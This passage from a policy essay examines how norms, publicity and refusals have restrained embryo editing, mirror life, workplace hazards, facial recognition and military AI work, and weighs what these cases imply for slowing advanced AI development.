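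The threat of disapproval also deters only people who expect it. He Jiankui had hired an American publicist and recorded YouTube videos announcing the births, which suggests that he expected controversy but also a good deal of admiration.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but they carried no penalties. Before the experiment, He Jiankui therefore faced little more than his peers' disapproval and the risk of losing his job, and neither stopped him. A court later sentenced him to prison under a general law on medical practice. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

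In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he also wanted to implant edited embryos, which is the closest this case comes to substitution. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known, but this is weak evidence that disapproval has restrained anyone, because the law also discourages the practice. Many countries ban it, and since December 2015 the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it.

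Public funding offers less leverage over germline editing, because Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos since the 1990s. Private investors have started to fund the work instead. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on germline editing. Within months, the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced another company, Manhattan Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that Tie now ran Origin Genomics, a New York startup that was testing its technology on cells. The startup aimed to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing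 genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

These companies have not openly defied the norm, since the 2015 summit called for safety research. Still, only about seven years after the scandal, an entrepreneur could advertise embryo editing to investors. Scientists' disapproval matters less to a company whose rewards will come from investors and prospective parents.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes.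 The foundation awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, and Chinese and German agencies also funded mirror biology.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist with a grant from Open Philanthropy, began studying the danger and took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists, hoping they would find a flaw in the argument, but none did. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. She and Glass became convinced that the danger was real.

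*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., December 2024) concluded that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Its 38 authors included researchers who had long hoped to create such bacteria. They recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue that goal and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for other purposes, such as drugs that the body breaks down more slowly.

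Shaming played almost no part in this. Adamala and Glass had no norm to break, and they changed their minds in private. The public hardly reacted even afterwards. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. No sanction was necessary because evidence about the danger changed how much the researchers valued success.

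Their restraint also fits a different game from the prisoner's dilemma that worries AI developers. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria would have limited benefits, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. A scientist who accepts this gains nothing by creating the bacteria, whether or not someone else already has. This is a harmony game, in which restraint is the best choice whatever others do. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which recommends that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects other countries of doing so. They worry about people who reject the warnings, think they can control the organism, or want a weapon.

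Some scientists reject at least part of the warning. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and would not survive well. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, argues that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. The sharpest practical disagreement is about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one, while Zhu thinks they could produce useful medicines. Zhu (2025) calls for an effort to bridge these views in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*

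An article for Think Global Health reported that, as far as its authors knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. There is no sign of substitution so far, but the norm has not faced a hard test. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that most experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so the researchers gave up a distant ambition and could keep much of their ordinary work. A laboratory a year from success might find it harder to stop.

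Formal restrictions have followed the scientists' change of mind. UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other private funders have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for governments to agree on "red lines", perhaps through a dedicated forum. The first major government restriction came on 20 July, when the United States Government (2026) included creating mirror organisms among the dangerous experiments that federal agencies may not fund.

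That policy does not make the work illegal. It states that stopping such research at every American organisation would require new legislation, and privately funded research generally falls outside federal biosafety rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind each year. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, and some scientists thought a ban premature, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from the journal *Science*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders would prepare the way for government action, and events in the United States have roughly followed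 that order.

### How AI differs

The table compares the three cases with AI on the factors that seem most likely to affect whether a professional norm holds. The entries are rough judgements, especially those for the number of groups.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Embryo editing | Mirror life | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do it | Probably dozens | Many fertility laboratories with gene-editing skills | None yet | A few at the frontier, more close behind |
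| Commercial reward | None yet | Small but growing | Small | Very large |
| Main source of money | Public grants | Private, in the United States | Public grants and foundations | Companies and investors |
| Visibility | High once published | Low until a birth | Fairly high, with many steps and unusual materials | Products visible, research mostly hidden |
| Expert opinion | Divided on the danger, willing to pause | Agreed that it was too early | Mostly agreed on the organism, divided on the steps towards it | Divided |

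AI's biggest advantage over the biological cases is that fewer groups would have to agree to hold back. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, whereas Asilomar brought together scientists from many laboratories. These companies also need enormous data centres, which are harder to conceal than a few edited embryos in a clinic, although outsiders cannot easily tell what the computers are doing.

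The financial differences are less encouraging. In 1974, a biologist who waited lost some months of publications. An AI company that waits may lose customers and investors to a rival, and neither group depends on the approval of AI researchers. Scientists can refuse to publish, hire or collaborate with someone who breaks a norm. That would matter a great deal to a university researcher but less to a company that keeps its best work secret. The United States was able to restrict mirror life with a footnote in a funding policy because the field relies heavily on grants. A similar footnote would hardly affect a company that pays for its own research, so governments would need legislation.

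Disagreement among experts matters less for a short pause than for a long one. The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous their work was, but most could accept that nobody knew and that waiting a few months would help. An indefinite ban requires more agreement. The opponents of mirror life won over colleagues by inviting them to refute a specific argument about immune systems and ecology. AI researchers have argued about catastrophic risk for years without reaching similar agreement, perhaps because the danger depends on systems whose behaviour nobody can yet predict. And a researcher who agrees about the danger may still think, as Aschenbrenner does, that a careful developer should build such systems first, an argument hardly any biologist makes for mirror bacteria.

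The biologists also gave up only a small part of their work. Berg's colleagues deferred two types of experiment within a new field, embryo researchers could still edit embryos that they did not implant, and chemists still make mirror proteins. In a general slowdown, AI researchers would give up much of their main work. These precedents, which campaigners against advanced AI sometimes cite, support a norm against one dangerous practice, such as letting an AI system train its successor without human review, better than they support a norm against building advanced AI at all. Even a narrow norm would need a body that employees could report breaches to, and Porteus and Mello had no such body in 2018.

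## Naming firms in public over workplace safety and facial recognition

Companies depend less than academic biologists on the good opinion of scientists, but they need staff and customers, and bad publicity can influence both. Its effect is hard to measure because the firms that get the most are usually the worst offenders, and they also differ from other firms in many ways. The best estimate relies on a US regulator's rule for publicising offenders, which happened to create something close to an experiment.

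### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States. Together with its state counterparts, it inspects less than 1 per cent of workplaces each year. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. In 2010 David Michaels, the agency's head, called this "regulation by shaming".

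Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to isolate the effect of publicity, in what economists call a regression discontinuity design. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first was far more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, and inspectors calculated penalties by a set method, so employers could not aim for a penalty just below it. If workplaces around the first employer later became safer than those around the second, publicity is the most likely reason.

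The main comparison in Johnson's online appendix covers 9,761 inspections, over the following three years, of workplaces in the same sector as a facility near the cut-off and within 5 km of it. OSHA did not apply its rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces around facilities just above the cut-off had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection. If press releases account for the whole difference, each one reduced violations per inspection by 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7, a fall of 73 per cent from the average of 2.3 without publicity. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 for this reduction, so the true effect could be much smaller.

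The evidence that there was an effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Penalties fell by similar proportions in all inspections and in those that OSHA had planned in advance, so a change in which workplaces OSHA inspected probably doesn't explain the result. In a 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson also looked at the years before 2009, when only two of the regions he studied used the $40,000 cut-off. Violations fell around facilities with penalties just above $40,000 in those two regions but did not change in the others. Press releases had no effect on workplaces in other sectors at any distance.

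Johnson's best-known figure is that one press release had the same effect as 210 additional inspections. It comes from multiplying a moderate effect by a large number of workplaces. A release cut violations within 50 km by about 30 per cent. An inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). But each facility near the cut-off had an average of more than 300 later inspections in its sector within 50 km. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and estimated that a release was equivalent to 40 or more inspections, so the figure depends heavily on how far the effect reaches.

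The evidence about the publicised employers is weaker. Employers with penalties just above the cut-off had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below it, but this estimate is based on only 468 inspections. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.6 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Publicity therefore seems to have worked mainly as a threat to employers OSHA had not yet named, much as the threat of exposure did in the laboratory games.

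The improvement showed no clear sign of fading over three years, although the estimates for shorter periods are imprecise. OSHA kept issuing releases during that time, so Johnson could not test what happens when publicity stops. OSHA later stopped sending out enforcement releases during the first Trump administration, according to the construction magazine ENR. Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that they stopped again after 16 January 2025. OSHA's *News Releases* page listed new cases in August 2026, including a brick manufacturer facing $496,000 in fines.

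### Why employers responded

Johnson thinks employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from workers, who might quit, demand higher pay or insist on safer conditions after reading about a dangerous workplace nearby. To test this, he compared places with strong and weak unions. Within 10 km of a publicised facility, violations fell by about 1.8 per inspection in counties with above-median unionisation and did not fall in other counties. He found a similar contrast between states that let workers decline to pay union dues and states that do not. Injuries appear to have fallen too. In the 2017 draft, workplaces near facilities just over the cut-off had 47 per cent fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, though this result was barely statistically significant.

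Another explanation is that managers read the releases and became more afraid of OSHA. Johnson argues against one version of this, in which managers learn which rules OSHA is enforcing. The kinds of violation described in the release should then have fallen more than other kinds, but both fell by 0.22 per inspection. However, the publicised kinds were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25 per cent and the others by 15 per cent, which weakens his argument. Managers may also have come to expect an inspection of any kind. That would not explain why unions mattered so much, but unionised workplaces differ from others in many ways, so the unions themselves may not be the cause.

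If Johnson is right about workers, the strength of a social sanction depends less on how many people disapprove than on whether they can penalize the firm. The same news about similar violations had a large effect where workers could bargain and no visible effect where they could not.

Publicity also had legal backing. Congress had already made employers responsible for safety and inspectors had recorded specific violations, so newspaper readers did not have to decide for themselves whether an unguarded machine was wrong. Employers could also comply without stopping production. A factory that installs guard rails still fills its orders, so it does not lose work to rivals.

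### An audit of facial analysis

The evidence on facial analysis comes from the AI industry itself, but the research design is much weaker. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one standard set of test photographs and 86 per cent of another, so a program could score well on both while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru instead used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to give a better balance of sex and skin type.

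They sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies in public the following February. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the percentage of faces that each program misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 |
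|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the findings, and the other two companies took about six months. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is better evidence than the timing alone that the audit prompted those updates.

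The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence about the effect of naming. Nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Five companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation. Kairos responded publicly to the first audit even though the audit had not named it, so the unnamed firms were under some pressure too.

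The companies might also have learned to pass this particular test. They did not have the photographs, but they could have reconstructed the set from the published paper. Scores also depended on which answers the tester counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only answers its program gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

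A program that is better at guessing sex is not necessarily better at recognising individuals, which is what police want. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms in 2019. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

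Still, three large companies probably fixed a fault within months because two researchers measured and publicised it. Naming rivals together may have helped, since a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as another improved. Customers could also use the error rates to choose a supplier. Each company therefore had a reason to fix its program whatever its rivals did, so this was a harmony game, and nobody had to persuade the companies to give up an advantage.

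The audit led companies to make facial recognition more accurate and therefore easier to sell, which was awkward for people who objected to the technology itself. To get more varied training data, IBM also compiled a large set of faces from photographs on Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

### Selling to the police

Critics of facial recognition also wanted companies to stop selling it to police. Civil rights groups, some shareholders and some employees pressed Amazon over Rekognition, its image-analysis service. A shareholder letter cited *Gender Shades*. The American Civil Liberties Union ran its own test, in which Rekognition wrongly matched members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon kept selling the service to police for about two years after these campaigns began.

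In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against racism in policing spread across the country. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could still use the technology. Fortune (2020) linked the decision to activists' and researchers' fears that facial recognition was inaccurate and racially biased. Microsoft repeated that it would not let US police use its facial recognition until there was a federal law.

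Two years of criticism based on the audits had not been enough to bring about these decisions, but the audits gave the protesters' demand a factual basis that journalists could report in a sentence. When IBM withdrew, Consumer Reports cited IBM's error rate of almost 35 per cent for darker-skinned women, which the company had since halved.

The three promises cost the companies different amounts. IBM gave up a line of business, though probably a small one. Microsoft restated an existing position, so it may have lost no sales. Amazon suspended one use of one feature of a service it continued to sell to everyone else. None of the companies gave up anything close to its main source of income.

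The promises have outlasted the protests, but they are narrow. Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date, the Associated Press reported. The moratorium covers only police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reported, based on archived copies of the terms, that this limit first appeared about two weeks after the announcement. In January 2024 the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons and nudity in images. The FBI would not comment, but Amazon said this use was consistent with the moratorium because Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces.

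A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon supplied facial recognition to UK police, which the company denies. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* covered the dispute in June 2024 and also noted that Microsoft barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Neither company is known to have withdrawn its pledge since then. IBM's pledge covered only "general purpose" products, and in 2023 it agreed to build a biometric system for the British Home Office that includes face matching.

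Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and other specialist vendors continued to sell facial recognition to American police, whose contracts mattered more to them than to the companies that withdrew, and they had less reason to care about a consumer brand. This is the clearest example of substitution in this section, and it fits the one-sided pattern in which disapproval stops only the firms that are sensitive to it. It is hard to say how much police use fell, if at all, because the three companies that withdrew were probably not the main suppliers.

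San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, instead barred their own agencies from using facial recognition. These bans apply to every vendor, so a less scrupulous company can't pick up the sales when another withdraws. But they cover only the places that adopt them, and Congress did not pass the federal law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for.

### From fixing a fault to stopping work

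OSHA and the auditors both publicised faults they could measure. An inspector could count missing guard rails, and anyone with suitable photographs could check an error rate. Few people would defend either fault. The companies that build frontier AI are easy to identify, but there is no agreed measure by which building it is a fault. A company accused of endangering humanity can answer that its models are safer than its rivals', and outsiders have no simple test to check that claim.

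The remedies were also cheap. A guard rail costs little, and correcting a classifier may pay for itself if the program then sells better. A company that works only on frontier AI would lose everything it expects to earn if it stopped. The police moratoria are closer to a demand to stop, but the police were a minor market for the three very large companies involved, and the vendors that depended on that market stayed in it.

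Customers had selfish reasons to care about the audit's findings, because a program that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women is a bad purchase. Catastrophic risk gives AI customers much less reason to switch. If a lab's next model endangers everyone, a customer who moves to another lab is in just as much danger and may lose access to the better model. A boycott would have to rely on moral conviction, or on customers who expected enough others to join them.

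AI companies are more exposed to pressure from their staff. Skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, so they have some of the bargaining power that seems to explain the effect in Johnson's study. But workers who read about a dangerous factory learned of a threat to themselves that their employer could remove without closing. Many AI researchers already know the arguments about risk and have chosen to do the work, and they would lose their jobs in a shutdown.

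Narrower demands resemble the successful cases more closely. Outsiders could run the same safety test on every leading developer's models, give the companies time to respond, and then name each company in the published results. A developer could improve its score without abandoning its product, and its rivals would have reason to follow. This could make AI safer but would not necessarily slow its development, since companies would probably find the improved models easier to sell, as they did with facial analysis.

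## Refusing military work at KAIST, Google and Anthropic

The companies that stopped selling facial recognition to the police had little reason to fear how the police would react. Armed forces are harder to refuse because they spend far more and their governments can punish a supplier that turns them down. In three disputes between 2018 and 2026, academics, then employees, and finally an AI company tried to keep AI out of some kinds of military work.

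### The KAIST boycott

KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February 2018. Korean newspapers reported that its projects included unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. A group of foreign AI researchers asked KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, to assure them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking "meaningful human control", and went public when he did not.

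In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until Shin gave the assurance. The letter's 57 signatories, from 30 countries, include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Another signatory, Luís Moniz Pereira, later worked on the simulations by Han and colleagues in which developers punish unsafe rivals, for example by refusing to collaborate with them.

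KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Shin said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after the letter's planned release. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) quoted the organiser, Toby Walsh, as saying AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields.

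This success was limited. Shin denied that KAIST had ever intended to build such weapons, and if that was true, he gave up nothing by promising not to. KAIST kept the centre and its partnership with Hanwha. The researchers got a public promise but no right to inspect the work. KAIST is not known to have broken the promise, but outsiders would probably not hear about it if it had.

Still, the boycott was well designed. It applied to the whole university, so professors who had nothing to do with weapons also had a reason to press Shin. The researchers promised to lift it as soon as he complied, which gave him an incentive to do so. The students whom Jacquet and colleagues exposed as the least generous had no such incentive in later rounds.

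For KAIST, this was probably a harmony game. Losing collaborators in 30 countries would have hurt it more than one line of weapons research would have helped, whatever other universities did. Hanwha faced no boycott and could have done the same research with its own engineers or another partner, so the effect on South Korean weapons may have been small.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined in 2017, but many of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018. By April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later reached about 4,000. They wanted Google to cancel Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*).

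Google first tried to gain time. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. About a dozen employees resigned in May. Gizmodo (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and quoted one employee who was "less and less impressed" with how managers treated people's concerns. More than a thousand academics signed a letter supporting the staff.

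On 1 June, Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to prevent a rebellion. Greene reportedly told employees that the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash*, 2018). But The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019 and had not ruled out other military contracts.

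A dozen resignations hardly matter to a company with about 85,000 employees, so managers must have feared losing many more. Machine-learning specialists could easily find other jobs at the time. Managers also had little to lose by giving in. Google had told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01 per cent of its parent company's annual revenue, although executives had hoped it would lead to much larger contracts.

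A week later, Google published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. As Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit*, the company also said it would still work with the military, so the employees got only part of what they had asked for. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications and might well have lost.

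Maven continued without Google, though the change of supplier may have delayed it. Fortune (2018) noted that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, months before the protest. Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts. Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, became the main supplier. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines and analyses battlefield data, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion.

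Google's pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, the company published new principles that omitted its list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. Google's rivals had already made similar changes. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US national-security agencies that November.

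Employees had also lost some of their influence. In April 2024, Google dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

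The Maven protest fits the one-sided pattern in which only firm A feels the sanction. Pressure from employees made refusal the better choice for Google, but Palantir faced no comparable pressure from its staff or customers. Among the companies that wanted the work, the game was probably deadlock, because none would have earned anything if all had refused. An organiser of a joint refusal would therefore have had no shared commercial interest to appeal to.

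### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, under looser terms than the public's. By January 2026, the terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the undisputed facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

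In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

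Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February.

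The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The dispute had begun over a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March, before most of the feared losses occurred. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's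 valuation had risen, but the judge said the company had avoided those losses because of the suspension.

### Two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. The table summarises the main rulings. The account of the second ruling comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
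|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most of its claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

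Both rulings can stand because the definitions differ. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The California ruling blocks the broadest measures, including Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Rita Lin, in California, noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, praised Claude, and raised no supply-chain risk until the argument became public. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority in Washington found that Anthropic's views on AI safety had not caused the exclusion. If Lin is right, a company that refuses quietly may only lose a contract, but if the majority is right, even a polite refusal can lead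 to a formal designation as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

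### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon moved away from Claude without waiting for the courts. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and investors were calling small military AI companies by April. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. According to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report, the Pentagon stopped using Claude in October, having missed its original end-of-August target because so many systems depended on Claude.

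Replacing Anthropic's models therefore took about seven months. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational effect (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He and Michael both had an interest in saying so, and neither gave test results that would allow a comparison between the old and new models. If the new models were as good and came without the two limits, Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent the uses it objected to, and at most delayed them until the replacement was complete.

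The government did not consistently avoid Anthropic, either. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Agencies seem to have been more willing to work with Anthropic when they could not easily get the same capability elsewhere.

### OpenAI's agreement and the boycott

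Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two principles and that the contract reflected them. But the language OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Amodei called the promised safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

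Many users responded by deleting ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls rose 295 per cent on 28 February from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of 9 per cent. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The organisers of the QuitGPT campaign soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers at the time. Even if every participant had cancelled a paid subscription, OpenAI would have lost 3 per cent of its subscribers.

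The pressure had some effect. On 2 March, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and said the company would add a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Public criticism came from several directions, so nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to lost customers. OpenAI kept the contract, and by September the Pentagon was using ChatGPT in Maven.

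The boycott also did not reduce demand for frontier AI. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude gave their money and data to another frontier developer. A boycott like this can reward a developer for its policy on weapons, but it would slow AI development only if users stopped using such products altogether or moved to a developer that was limiting its own AI development.

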